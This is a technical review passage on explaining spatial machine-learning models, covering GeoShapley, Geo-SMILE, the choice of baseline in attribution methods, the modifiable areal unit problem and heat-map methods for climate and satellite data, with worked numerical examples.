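| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13.75 |
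| Garage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15.5 |
| Location | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Garage and location | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |

With four rows and four unknowns, the solution is exact. The base is 13.75, the location effect is $16.5-13.75=2.75$, and the garage gets $15.5-13.75=1.75$. The interaction is what remains:

$$\phi_{(GEO,X)}=19-16.5-15.5+13.75=0.75$$

Ordinary Shapley values would be 3.125 for location and 2.125 for the garage, because each would take half of the interaction.

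With more attributes there are more rows than columns, and GeoShapley finds the best fit by weighted least squares, as Kernel SHAP does. If $Z$ is the table of zeros and ones, $W$ contains the Kernel SHAP weights and $v$ the average predictions, the parts are

$$\phi=(Z^{T}WZ)^{-1}Z^{T}Wv$$

Treating location as one player also reduces the number of combinations to evaluate. With two attributes and two coordinates, the number falls from 16 to eight. Li's paper gives a separate formula for each part, but in the garage example the results are 3.125, 2.125 and 0.375, which with the base add up to 19.375 instead of 19, so the regression is the version to use.

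A weakness of the regression itself is that it has no column for an interaction between two attributes. Suppose a model ignores location and adds 1 to the price only if a house has both a garage and a garden, and the reference house has neither. Solving the regression gives 1/3 to the garage, 1/3 to the garden, −1/3 to location and 1/3 to each attribute's interaction with location. The sum is correct, but location gets credit although the model never uses it. Li writes that the location terms are zero when a model has no spatial effects. That is true if the attributes don't interact with one another, but in boosted trees and neural networks they usually do.

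Dividing an attribute's two parts by its distance from the mean gives a coefficient for that location, similar to those of GWR:

$$\hat\beta_j=\frac{\phi_j+\phi_{(GEO,j)}}{x_j-\bar{x}_j}$$

For the eastern house with a garage, the formula gives $(1.75+0.75)/(1-0.5)=5$, the correct value. For a western house with a garage, the interaction is −0.75 and the formula gives $(1.75-0.75)/0.5=2$, which is also correct.

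SA-SHAP, or spatially adjusted SHAP, which Vahidnia introduced in 2026, deals with the interaction differently. According to Mohammadi and Aslansefat, it returns interactions with location to the attributes, and the results matched MGWR's coefficients for ride-hailing trips in Chicago. In the garage example, this would leave three ways to divide the same 5.25 points:

| | Location | Garage | Interaction |
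|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 3.125 | 2.125 | – |
| GeoShapley | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| SA-SHAP, if the garage gets the whole interaction | 2.75 | 2.5 | – |

The match with MGWR is less surprising given that 2.5 is also the numerator in Li's formula for the coefficient. No experiment could show how to split the 0.75 between the garage and the eastern location, because it arises only when the two occur together. GeoShapley does show the 0.75 separately.

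### A test with known effects

Li tested GeoShapley on 2,500 artificial observations, one for each cell of a 50 by 50 grid. The outcome followed a known formula:

$$y=f_0(\text{place})+\beta_1(\text{place})\,X_1+\beta_2(\text{place})\,X_2+2X_3+X_4^2$$

The location effect $f_0$ is a dome that peaks in the middle of the grid. The coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ change steadily along the two diagonals. $X_3$ has a straight-line effect and $X_4$ has a U-shaped effect, and both effects are the same everywhere. All four attributes are random numbers between −2 and 2.

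He first applied GeoShapley directly to the formula, without training a model, and it recovered every part. He then added noise to the outcome, which limited $R^2$ to at most 0.975, and trained seven models.

| Model | $R^2$ on new data | Effects recovered by GeoShapley |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.757 | Constant effects only |
| Random forest | 0.906 | Noisy and inaccurate maps with traces of the true patterns |
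| MGWR | 0.943 (on its own training data) | Spatial patterns partly distorted, U-shape missing |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.964 | Spatial trends and the U-shape |
| Support vector machine | 0.969 | Almost everything |
| Gaussian process | 0.971 | Almost everything |
| Neural network | 0.971 | Almost everything |

GeoShapley made no errors when applied to the formula itself, so the noise in the random forest's maps most likely comes from the forest. The forest's maps were poor even though its $R^2$ of 0.906 would satisfy most analysts. Li suggests that the three best models did well because they produce smooth functions, while trees predict in steps.

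Deng, Li and Wang (2025), in *Improving the Computational Efficiency and Explainability of GeoAggregator*, found a similar difference between XGBoost and a transformer, a type of neural network that uses attention weights. Both models captured the true coefficients, but XGBoost's maps had more stray points and visible straight edges. On a laptop, GeoShapley took about 1,800 seconds to compute the transformer's smoother maps and 100 seconds to compute XGBoost's.

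These simulations are easier than real data in two ways. The attributes in Li's test are unrelated to location, whereas in real data large gardens and new houses cluster in certain districts. The simulated attributes also don't interact with one another, so the test could not have revealed the misplaced credit in the garage and garden example.

### Moran eigenvectors and learned encodings

Coordinates are not the only way to tell a model where something is. Some analysts use Moran eigenvectors, which are map patterns calculated from a table $C$ of which places are neighbours. The software centres the table, so that its rows and columns each sum to zero, and splits it into patterns $E$ and their strengths $\Lambda$:

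$$\left(I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}'\right)C\left(I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}'\right)=E\Lambda E'$$

For four cells in a line, the pattern with the highest strength is roughly 1.6, 1, −1, −1.6, which slopes smoothly from one end to the other. The pattern with the lowest strength is roughly −0.6, 1, −1, 0.6, which changes sign at every step. A real map has as many patterns as places. An analyst gives the model perhaps 200 of the broader patterns as extra columns, which the model can combine into almost any smooth surface.

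Earlier studies had reported large gains from adding eigenvectors. In one by Islam and colleagues, $R^2$ rose by 0.2 to 0.25, but the baseline models had no information about location. Hu and colleagues also tried plain coordinates when predicting house prices in Fairfax, Virginia. Their random forest had an $R^2$ of 0.855 without location, 0.883 with coordinates and 0.887 with eigenvectors.

In the simulation by Li and Peng described earlier, models predicted better with coordinates than with eigenvectors. On a grid, a neural network called TabNet reached an $R^2$ of 0.955 with coordinates and at most 0.872 with eigenvectors. Its $R^2$ fell below 0.6 with all 200 eigenvectors, probably because it had too many columns to choose from. The difference was smaller for boosted trees, which reached 0.942 with coordinates and at most 0.915 with eigenvectors. GeoShapley, treating the whole set of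 eigenvectors as one player, still recovered the main patterns in the true coefficients, but its maps also contained small blotches from the finer eigenvectors.

Coordinates do so well because these models can build map patterns from them. A tree with eight levels of splits can divide a map into as many as 256 rectangles and predict a different value in each. Li and Peng mention two cases where this isn't enough. The first is when neighbours tend to differ, as when competing shops locate far apart. The models in Li and Peng's demonstration largely missed this alternating pattern. The second is data on flows, such as migration from New York to Florida, where the important links have little to do with distance.

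Coordinates can also misrepresent distance on a globe, because longitudes of 179.9 and −179.9 degrees are close together on the ground but at opposite ends of the number scale. Location encoders, which are networks that turn coordinates into an embedding, can avoid this problem. Kiv (2026), in *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?*, tested whether GeoShapley can recover known coefficients from models that use such embeddings. The benchmark covered eleven encoders on a small grid, US counties and the whole globe, and scored each map of recovered coefficients by its correlation with the true map.

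For the harder of the two coefficients, plain coordinates scored 0.926 on the globe, and the best encoder scored 0.991. On the grid and the counties, no encoder beat coordinates by more than 0.02. The differences were much larger when the model had only the embedding. The three encoders that did best on the globe still scored about 0.98 there, but they scored only 0.56 to 0.64 on the grid, where most of the others scored about 0.85 or more. Kiv therefore recommends keeping the coordinates alongside any embedding.

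### House prices in Seattle

Li's main example with real data uses 16,581 house sales in and around Seattle from 2014 and 2015. The inputs were the coordinates and eight attributes, including living area, construction grade, age, view and whether the house was on the waterfront. XGBoost was the most accurate of six models, with an $R^2$ of 0.908 on new data, and its errors had almost no spatial pattern (a Moran's I of 0.037). The reference data were 50 representative houses, and the base price was about $431,000.

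The model predicted the base-10 logarithm of the price, so an attribution of $\phi$ multiplies the predicted price by $10^{\phi}$ instead of adding dollars to it. The highest location effect, about 0.35, multiplies the price by about 2.2, an increase of 123 per cent. The lowest, about −0.25, reduces it by 43 per cent. Location alone can make one house's predicted price almost four times that of another with the same attributes ($2.23/0.57\approx3.9$). Half of all houses had a location effect between −25 and +33 per cent.

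Location's effect on price had a wider range than any attribute's. Living area changed prices by −36 to +60 per cent and construction grade by −18 to +62 per cent. The location effect was highest in central and northern Seattle and around Bellevue, a city across Lake Washington, and lowest in the southern outskirts. This pattern closely resembled maps from two statistical studies of prices in the same area, one of which used MGWR.

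Interactions with location were weak. Even the strongest, with age, was not statistically significant for most houses. In older districts such as Queen Anne and Capitol Hill, however, age raised the price. Li cites a newspaper report that many old houses there had recently been remodelled. The model had no variable for remodelling, so age may have served as a substitute for it there.

### Moving places while keeping their attributes

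Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026) test how location affects a model's predictions. Their method, Geo-SMILE, moves places around the map while keeping their attributes fixed, and records how the predictions change.

In the garage example, moving an eastern house with a garage to the west lowers its prediction from 19 to 12, a difference of 7. GeoShapley instead compares the house's prediction with what it would be at an average location, 15.5. This difference is 3.5, half as large because half of the reference houses are in the east. GeoShapley splits it into a location effect and an interaction, which a relocation test combines.

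The full procedure has these steps:

1. Divide the map into places, such as census areas or clusters of house sales.
2. Choose a few places at random and give each the central coordinates of another randomly chosen place. Slightly shift all coordinates at random as well.
3. Run the fitted model on the altered data and average the predictions over all observations. Repeat this ten times with different destinations and take the mean.
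4. Do the same for 4,000 random selections of places.
5. Weight each selection by $\exp[-(D/\sigma)^2]$, where $D$ measures how much the move changed the distribution of coordinates and $\sigma$ is a typical value of $D$. Selections that changed little count more.
6. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the average prediction from which places moved.

The surrogate has one coefficient for each place. A place's "GeoSensitivity" is its coefficient with the sign reversed. A positive value means predictions are higher when the place stays where it is. A separate analysis replaces attributes with their median values while keeping the coordinates fixed.

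Mohammadi and Aslansefat tested this on XGBoost models for three cities. One predicted next month's crimes in small census areas of Hull, in northern England. The others used Li's data on Seattle house prices and Chicago ride-hailing trips.

| | Hull | Seattle | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 168 census areas | 100 clusters of sales | 160 clusters of census tracts |
| $R^2$ of the XGBoost model | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.794 |
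| $R^2$ of the surrogate for attributes | 0.910 | 0.989 | 0.940 |
| $R^2$ of the surrogate for relocation | 0.906 | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| Top-20 overlap after a change at the edge of the map | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.865 |

The surrogates imitate the XGBoost models well on selections of places they were not fitted to. The weights in step 5 seem to matter little, since an unweighted surrogate scored almost the same. For the last row, the researchers added an area at the edge of the map and compared the 20 most sensitive places before and after. The overlap, measured as the number of places on both lists divided by the number on either, stayed high in all three cities.

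Only Hull had an outside standard for comparison, from a crime expert who had named the ten most relevant attributes and marked the parts of the city most informative about crime. Seven of the expert's ten attributes were among Geo-SMILE's top ten. Of the 20 most sensitive places, 16 were in the marked areas, compared with about seven expected by chance.

The ranking of all 168 places is much less convincing, with an AUROC (also called AUC) of only 0.60. Most of that score comes from the top 20 places. For the other 148, the published figures imply an AUROC just under 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

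The significance test for the 20 places puts the probability of such an overlap arising by chance at about 1 in 80,000, but it assumes the places are interchangeable and does not adjust for spatial autocorrelation. If sensitive places cluster and the expert marked a few large areas, one chance overlap can produce many matches. The standard also came from one person, who judged where crime patterns are informative rather than where the model relies on coordinates, so even perfect agreement would not show that the explanation is faithful.

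A more serious problem in Hull is that the coordinates didn't make the model more accurate. Its $R^2$ was 0.8952 with them and 0.8957 without, presumably because each area's own crime history already contained most of the useful information. An equally accurate model without coordinates would have a GeoSensitivity of zero everywhere, so the map of sensitive places describes one of several equally good models and gives little information about Hull.

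Relocation can also create houses that could not exist, such as a waterfront house on an inland hill. Mohammadi and Aslansefat acknowledge this and suggest restricting the destinations in future work. They also note that a place with more observations can get a larger coefficient simply because moving it alters more of the average.

### Missing variables

The Seattle model has no columns for schools, jobs, parks or public transport. These vary across the city, so the model can account for them only through the coordinates and any correlated attributes. Li attributes the high location effects to employers such as Amazon, good school districts and zoning rules that limit new housing. A sceptic could reply that the location effect is then just the combined effect of whatever the analyst left out. *Reframing Spatial Dependence as Geographic Feature Attribution* (2025) describes an extreme case,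 in which models have only coordinates as inputs. In such models, the location effect is the whole difference between a prediction and the average.

Suppose the eastern half of the city in the garage example is also its best school district. A column for the district would be identical to $E$. As with the two temperature rasters, equally accurate models can divide the credit differently between the two columns, so the location effect could be 2.75 or zero. GeoShapley and MGWR agree on the Seattle map, but both lacked the same variables, so their agreement doesn't show whether an effect comes from location or from a missing variable.

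Li replies in his later chapter that some influences of a place, such as its history, its culture and people's attachment to it, can't be measured, but that a location effect can capture their combined contribution. This is a fair defence of including location in the model, but the size of the effect doesn't show how much comes from culture and how much from a variable that could easily have been added, such as school district. The practical test is to add the available variables and see how much of the location effect remains. Some users, such as a valuer who wants to know what the model would predict for the same house in Bellevue, need only the total effect, whatever its causes.

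The location effect can also be too small. The study of African forests showed that a model can use climate and satellite variables to infer roughly where a place is. GeoShapley will then attribute the effect to those variables instead of location.

Statisticians have a related concern about the local intercept in GWR, which is the counterpart of the location effect. *Scalable GWR* (2019) omits its map of intercepts, following Nakaya's advice that the estimates depend too heavily on local correlations among the explanatory variables. GeoShapley has the same difficulty, since a machine-learning model must separate location from the attributes using the same correlated data.

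### Curves that look like differences between places

*Are We Modelling Spatially Varying Processes or Non-linear Relationships?*, by Sachdeva, Fotheringham and colleagues, warns that GWR's coefficients can vary even when the relationship is the same everywhere, as in the earlier example of house sizes. Suppose that $y=x^2$ in every place and that $x$ equals the distance east in kilometres. The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, so GWR's coefficient is about 2 at kilometre 1, 10 at kilometre 5 and 18 at kilometre 9, and the effect of $x$ seems to grow towards the east.

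GeoShapley does not automatically solve this. Because $x$ and $e$ are equal at every observation, the formulas $x^2$, $e\cdot x$ and $e^2$ all fit the data perfectly, and a machine-learning model could learn any of them. Take a place where both are 4 and measure its prediction of 16 against a reference place where both are 2, with a prediction of 4:

| What the model learned | Location | $x$ | Interaction |
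|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| $e\cdot x$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $e^2$ | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Each row correctly describes its model, but an analyst could conclude from them that $x$ has a curved effect, an effect that varies from place to place, or no effect.

Harris (2019) describes a similar problem in choosing between regressions for spatial autocorrelation and regressions for spatial heterogeneity, where non-linearity may be a third effect. He concludes that the choice requires knowledge of the data and the question. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend checking for non-linearity before interpreting local coefficients as differences between places, and offer a simple screening procedure. One obvious warning sign is a pattern in a plot of the coefficients against the local values of $x$, which here would be a straight line with a slope of 2.

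Weighting observations by attribute similarity as well as proximity can help in some cases. *M-SGWR* (Lessani, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and reports a better fit than GWR and MGWR in two simulations and one application. But when $x$ rises steadily from west to east, the places with similar values are also the nearest, so this weighting cannot separate the two explanations either.

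The ambiguity disappears if $x$ takes high and low values in the same area. At kilometre 5, a place with $x=2$ has $y=4$ if the true formula is $x^2$ and $y=10$ if it is $e\cdot x$. Li's simulation varied in this way, which is why flexible models could recover both the U-shaped effect of $X_4$ and the varying coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$. In Li and Peng's data, one variable had both a U-shaped effect and one that differed between places, and the best models recovered both. When Kiv added a curved effect to one variable, the correlation between its estimated and true coefficients fell by only 0.02 to 0.07.

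We can also have good reasons to expect real differences between places. Fotheringham and Sachdeva argue in *Modelling spatial processes in quantitative human geography* that processes involving human behaviour may vary over space and that MGWR's bandwidths indicate the distances over which these processes stay roughly constant. But MGWR would also choose a narrow bandwidth in the example of $y=x^2$, because a straight line fits a curve only over a short stretch.

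## The reference case and the spatial unit of an explanation

Suppose a linear model adds €2,000 to the predicted price of a flat for each square metre of floor area. The attribution of floor area is this coefficient times the difference from the reference mean, so anyone explaining the price of a flat of 120 square metres has to choose a mean. Flats in the city average 100 square metres, but those in the flat's own district, where many large families live, average 140:

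$$2{,}000\times(120-100)=+40{,}000\qquad 2{,}000\times(120-140)=-40{,}000$$

Both attributions are correct. If floor area is the only input, the predicted price is €240,000, which is €40,000 more than the model's price for the average flat in the city and €40,000 less than its price for the average flat in the district. A reference of zero gives a third attribution, +€240,000, but it compares the flat with one that has zero floor area. The fitted model doesn't determine which mean to use as the reference. A buyer choosing between districts would probably want the city mean, while an owner who wonders why the neighbours' flats are worth more would want the district mean.

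With maps and images, the analyst must also choose the unit that receives the attribution, such as a pixel, a block of pixels or a whole layer of data. This choice can change the result as much as the choice of reference case.

### Four baselines for one climate prediction

In *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023) tested how much the choice of reference affects explanations of a climate neural network. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from the climate model CESM2. The simulations follow the same emissions scenario but differ in natural fluctuations such as El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific.

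A small neural network used one simulation's temperature map for one year, with 10,512 grid cells, to predict that year's global average temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations. This averaging removes most natural fluctuations, so the network had to separate them from the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases. On ten simulations kept for testing, its average error was 0.068 °C.

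The researchers then explained the network's prediction of 15.4 °C for 2022 in one simulation. They used integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, each with four baselines. In both methods, the attributions of all the cells add up to 15.4 °C minus the network's output for the baseline map.

| Baseline map | Output for baseline | Sum of attributions | Question | Main regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 | Why is the Earth not at 0 °C? | Everything between 55° south and 55° north, parts of Antarctica |
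| Average of 1850–80 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 | What made 2022 warmer than the 19th century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

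The Himalayas were among the most important regions when the baseline was the 19th century, but not when it was zero. Much of the deep tropics was important only with the zero baseline. The zero-baseline heat map mostly shows that low latitudes store heat from the sun, which is true in any year and has little to do with climate change.

The other baselines showed more about what the network had learned. The high latitudes contributed little, although they had warmed strongly since the 19th century. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be reliable predictors. The attributions also did not highlight the strong El Niño pattern in the 2025 map, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore such events. A 30-year average would have shown this less clearly, because individual events largely cancel out in it.

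With the same baseline, the two methods produced almost identical maps, so here the baseline mattered far more than the method. A network with 12 hidden layers instead of two gave very similar results. The maps explain only one prediction, but their dependence on the baseline follows from the arithmetic, so showing it does not require a large sample.

With some methods, the analyst does not choose the baseline. Input times gradient normally uses a baseline of zero, as does layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Any cell with a value of zero then gets an attribution of zero, even if that value matters for the prediction.

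The meaning of zero as a reference depends on the data. In a map of temperature anomalies, zero is the usual temperature, which is a sensible reference. In degrees Celsius it is the freezing point of water, and in kelvins it is absolute zero. If a linear model gives a cell a weight of 0.01, a temperature of 15 °C gets an attribution of 0.15 relative to zero. In kelvins the same temperature is 288 and gets 2.88, although the model's predictions are the same once its constant is adjusted.

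### The search for a neutral reference

Mamalakis and colleagues see less need for several baselines when a network chooses between classes, because the classes already provide a comparison, such as forest versus farmland. Following the inventors of integrated gradients, they recommend a single baseline that contains no information and makes all classes equally likely.

Xing and Sieber doubt that such a baseline is easy to find for geographic data. They argue that GeoAI models depend so heavily on spatial patterns that "even neutral data will likely activate in some layers" of the network. For example, a black image can look like calm water, a uniformly grey one can look like a car park, and an elevation of zero suggests a coast.

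Xing and Sieber's own evidence is thin, however. They applied SHAP to a network that sorts aerial photographs into 21 land-use classes, but they discuss only two photographs. One shows an overpass that the network mistook for a mobile home park. For this photograph, SHAP found nothing of predictive value in the network's second layer. Xing and Sieber attribute this to the reference points but report no comparison with other reference points.

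An analyst can test a candidate baseline by running the network on it. With 21 classes, a neutral image should give each of them a probability of about 5 per cent. But several different images may pass this test. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two pixels, $x_1+x_2$, and a score of 2 is neutral. For an image in which both pixels have the value 2, the score is 4. These are the attributions with two neutral baselines:

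| Baseline | Score of baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=2,\;x_2=0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1=0,\;x_2=2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two heat maps are opposites, so choosing a reference with a neutral score is not enough to determine the explanation. Methods that alter or move places also require a choice of reference. Geo-SMILE, for example, uses median attributes and randomly chosen destinations.

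### References from the neighbourhood

Another approach compares each place with its surroundings instead of using a neutral reference. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Local Spatial TreeSHAP*, did this for 779 communities in two Beijing districts that flooded in July 2023. They predicted residents' perceptions of their community's resilience from nine variables, including rainfall, road density and the density of public facilities. They fitted a separate random forest for each community, using its 50 nearest neighbours and giving more weight to the closer ones. Earlier studies had applied standard SHAP to such forests without reporting the reference as a choice.

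When an input is missing, SHAP's method for trees follows both branches of any split on that input and averages the results. It normally weights each branch by the number of training rows in it, but Zhao and colleagues weight the rows by their distance from the community.

Suppose a decision tree splits only on road density and predicts a resilience of 25 for communities with dense roads and 15 for the rest. If 80 per cent of all communities have dense roads, the reference is $0.8\times25+0.2\times15=23$, and a mountain village with few roads gets an attribution of $15-23=-8$. If the reference instead gives more weight to communities near the village, and those with dense roads carry only 30 per cent of the weight, the reference is 18 and the attribution is −3. The village's predicted resilience is far below the regional average but only slightly below the average for the surrounding mountains.

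In practice the correction may be smaller than this. Each forest is trained on only 50 nearby communities, so software that counts only those rows already uses a fairly local reference.

Local references also make it harder to compare places. One semi-mountainous community had a predicted resilience of 18.33 against a baseline of 19.10, and one in the high mountains had 17.42 against 18.55. An attribution of −0.5 for rainfall would be relative to 19.10 in the first community and 18.55 in the second, so a map of these attributions cannot rank communities on a common scale by how much rainfall lowered their predicted resilience.

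A local reference can also make relationships look more variable than they are, because subtracting a local average removes broad patterns from any map. Suppose tree cover rises steadily from 10 to 60 per cent across six districts from west to east, and its coefficient is the same everywhere. If the reference for each district is the average of itself and its immediate neighbours, the four inner districts all get an attribution of zero. The pattern almost disappears, although the relationship doesn't vary. Zhao and colleagues found that their attributions had less spatial autocorrelation than the predictors, with a Moran's I 66 per cent lower on average, and conclude that the mechanisms of resilience vary more over space than physical and social conditions do. The subtraction may account for some of this difference, so comparing the attributions with ordinary SHAP values for the same forest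 models would have been more informative than comparing them with the predictors.

### Pixels, patches and layers

Attributions also depend on how much of the input the method changes at once. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues point out in their slides *The Influence of Feature Aggregation for Explainable AI for High-Dimensional Geoscience Applications* that a network that detects clouds should not react when a single pixel changes. Suppose the network reports a cloud if at least three of four pixels are white, and all four are white. Blanking any one pixel doesn't change the output, so each pixel's importance is zero and so is their sum, even though the network stops reporting a cloud when all four are blanked together.

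Shapley values would give each pixel a quarter of the credit, because they are also calculated from cases in which other pixels are missing. But when inputs interact, Shapley values too can depend on how the inputs are grouped, as they did with latitude and longitude.

*Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in FogNet, a convolutional network that forecasts coastal fog in southern Texas. The version studied predicts, 24 hours ahead, whether visibility at an airport in Port Aransas will be below 6,400 metres. Its input is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with 384 layers, most of which hold one weather variable at one height and time. Each forecast therefore uses 393,216 input values.

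They measured permutation importance for three kinds of unit:

- Five groups of layers: wind; turbulence and humidity; temperature and relative humidity at different heights; moisture, visibility and vertical air movement; and sea surface temperature.
- Each of the 384 layers.
- Patches of neighbouring cells within each layer.

They added up the scores of the smaller units to compare the results. The group with temperatures at different heights had almost no importance when they shuffled patches, about as much as wind or turbulence when they shuffled whole layers, and clear importance when they shuffled the whole group. The group with moisture and vertical air movement instead fell from first place with patches and layers to last place with whole groups.

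A possible explanation is that fog often forms under a temperature inversion, in which the air gets warmer with height. No single temperature layer shows an inversion, so changing one patch does little harm, while shuffling all the layers together destroys the information. Krell and colleagues infer that FogNet had learned large-scale patterns in temperature, wind and turbulence. Moisture and sea temperature stayed important even in small patches, which suggests that the network used them at a finer scale.

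Someone who had looked only at patches might have removed the temperature layers as useless. According to the slides, that group accounts for about 20 per cent of the model's performance. (The slide calls it "wind", but the list of groups in the same slides describes it as the temperature profile.)

The patches also gave a misleading picture of which areas FogNet relies on. Their SHAP values were highest around the airport, which suggested that the network made little use of conditions offshore. But small patches are bad at detecting broad patterns, which may well extend over the sea. Patch size also varied within a single map. To save time, the software repeatedly halves each layer, splitting the pieces with the largest values first, so influential areas appear in more detail than the rest.

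The inference about scale is plausible, but correlation can produce the same disagreement. In the earlier example of two nearly identical temperature rasters, the model that used both equally had learned no pattern, yet shuffling them one at a time revealed only half of their joint importance. Temperatures at neighbouring heights and in neighbouring cells are also strongly correlated, so redundancy may explain some of the importance that the patches missed.

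Three runs with patches, each taking 80 hours, disagreed about which patches mattered, although they largely agreed on the layers. Two other methods, one based on Shapley values and one that retrains the network without a group, ranked the five groups differently. Krell and colleagues trust their interpretation more because importance fell at each step from groups to layers to patches. They say a difference between only two kinds of unit could more easily have been an accident.

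An explanation also depends on which cases it covers. Across all 2,228 test cases, only 67 of which had fog, the five groups had similar SHAP values. When the researchers separated the cases by outcome, the moisture group had the strongest influence towards a forecast of fog.

### Resolution, extent, labels and audience

Xing and Sieber describe four problems of scale in explaining geographic models.

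As with Grad-CAM, the layer that the analyst explains limits the spatial resolution of the explanation. In the ninth convolutional layer of VGG16, one cell stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so a narrow road may no longer be visible as a separate object.

Extent is the area that the data cover. When analysts cut a large image into tiles, one tile may contain a strip of concrete but not the terminal that would identify the strip as part of an airport. No explanation of the model's prediction for that tile can attribute the prediction to the terminal.

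Labels differ in spatial scale. A group of trees can be labelled as green space, a park or a forest, and a small area of water as a pond, a lake or a meander. SHAP can show which pixels raised the score for "park", but not whether "park" was a suitable label or whether the list of available labels lacked a better one. Two networks trained on the same photographs but with different lists of labels would need different explanations.

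Finally, audiences need different amounts of detail. A specialist repairing the network may want attributions for individual layers, while a planner may want them for whole neighbourhoods. But combining pixels into neighbourhoods makes the explanation depend on where someone draws the boundaries.

### When merging tracts reverses a ranking

This dependence is the modifiable areal unit problem. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, divides it into scale (the number and size of the units) and zoning (their shape and boundaries).

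Both can change which variable appears most important. Suppose a linear model predicts cases of heat-related illness from tree cover and income in four census tracts with equal populations, arranged in a square. These are the attributions:

| Area | Tree cover | Income |
|---|---|---|
| North-west tract | +6 | +4 |
| North-east tract | −6 | +4 |
| South-west tract | +6 | −4 |
| South-east tract | −6 | −4 |
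| Average size, four tracts | 6 | 4 |
| Average size, merged into north and south | 0 | 4 |
| Average size, merged into west and east | 6 | 0 |

Tree cover is more important than income in the original tracts. Merging them into a northern and a southern half averages +6 with −6, so tree cover loses all its importance and income ranks first. Merging them into a western and an eastern half has the opposite effect. The model's coefficients and the reference are the same in all three cases. In practice, an analyst would often retrain the model on the merged data, which could also change the coefficients.

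Mennis notes that larger units tend to produce stronger correlations because they hide variation within each unit, and that a relationship can change sign. Applying a result for an area to everyone in it is also a mistake. In his map of south-eastern Pennsylvania, no county is more than 12 per cent Hispanic, but a map by census tract shows the Hispanic population is concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. An attribution for a whole county would describe few of its residents well.

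Abdollahpour, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Data aggregation impacts on built environment-mode share models around public transit stations*, studied how people travel to work around 2,794 rail and rapid-bus stations in the United States. They described each station's surroundings using several kinds of area, including circles, census block groups and the area within a certain distance along the streets. The choice of area affected both statistical and machine-learning models, but areas measured along the streets were less sensitive than the others. Some variables, such as employment density and the density of street intersections, remained robust. Changing the unit does not always overturn a result, but researchers need to try more than one unit to find out.

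### What an explanation should state

The researchers above have proposed rules for different parts of the problem:

- Mamalakis and colleagues want every study to state its baseline and choose one that fits the scientific question. Anyone comparing explanation methods should use the same baseline for all of them, or the methods may seem to disagree when they do not.
- For models fitted separately to each place, Zhao and colleagues recommend a reference with the same geographic weights as the model.
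- Krell and colleagues advise testing several groupings and limiting each conclusion to the unit tested. A low score for a patch means only that changing this patch by itself had little effect.
- Abdollahpour and colleagues tell planners to account for the choice of areal unit and apply several methods. Mennis adds that a result is not necessarily invalid if it appears at only one scale, since this may indicate the scale at which the process operates.
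- Xing and Sieber suggest restoring the original coordinates to explanations of tiled images, and taking labels from disciplines related to geography rather than from computer science.

None of these rules deals directly with the study area, but the choice of area matters whenever the reference is an average over it. If the analyst in the opening example adds the suburbs to the data and the mean floor area rises from 100 to 130 square metres, the flat's attribution changes from +€40,000 to −€20,000, even if the coefficient stays the same. A complete statement would be that floor area adds €40,000 to the predicted price of this flat, compared with the average of 100 square metres for all flats sold within the city limits in 2025.

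## Heat maps for satellite images and climate fields

A heat map can contain thousands of attributions, and different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) explained how a network recognised the decade of a simulated temperature map for 2068. Heat maps from two common methods agreed over Australia and the Antarctic but had opposite signs in some other areas. Whether a reader concluded that temperatures in those areas had pointed the network towards or away from the right decade could therefore depend on which heat map they saw.

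### How the methods compute a map

For a network with output $f$ and pixels $x_i$, these are the formulas for the gradient and for input times gradient:

$$R_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For integrated gradients, with $m$ steps from a baseline image $x'$ to the real one, the formula is

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')}$$

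Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough. For occlusion, the attribution is the drop in the probability $P_c$ of class $c$ when a patch covers position $(i,j)$:

$$O_{ij}=P_c-P_c^{\,\text{patch at }(i,j)}$$

These methods can disagree, for example, when an image shows a large volcano that adds 1 to a network's "volcano" score and a small one that adds 0.5, but the score cannot exceed 1.

| Method | Large volcano | Small volcano |
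|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The gradient is zero because the score is already at its limit, so a slightly stronger signal from either volcano doesn't change it. Covering the large volcano lowers the score to 0.5, but covering the small one leaves it at 1. Along the path from the black image to the real one, the score rises for the first two-thirds and then stays flat. Integrated gradients therefore gives each volcano an attribution equal to two-thirds of its signal.

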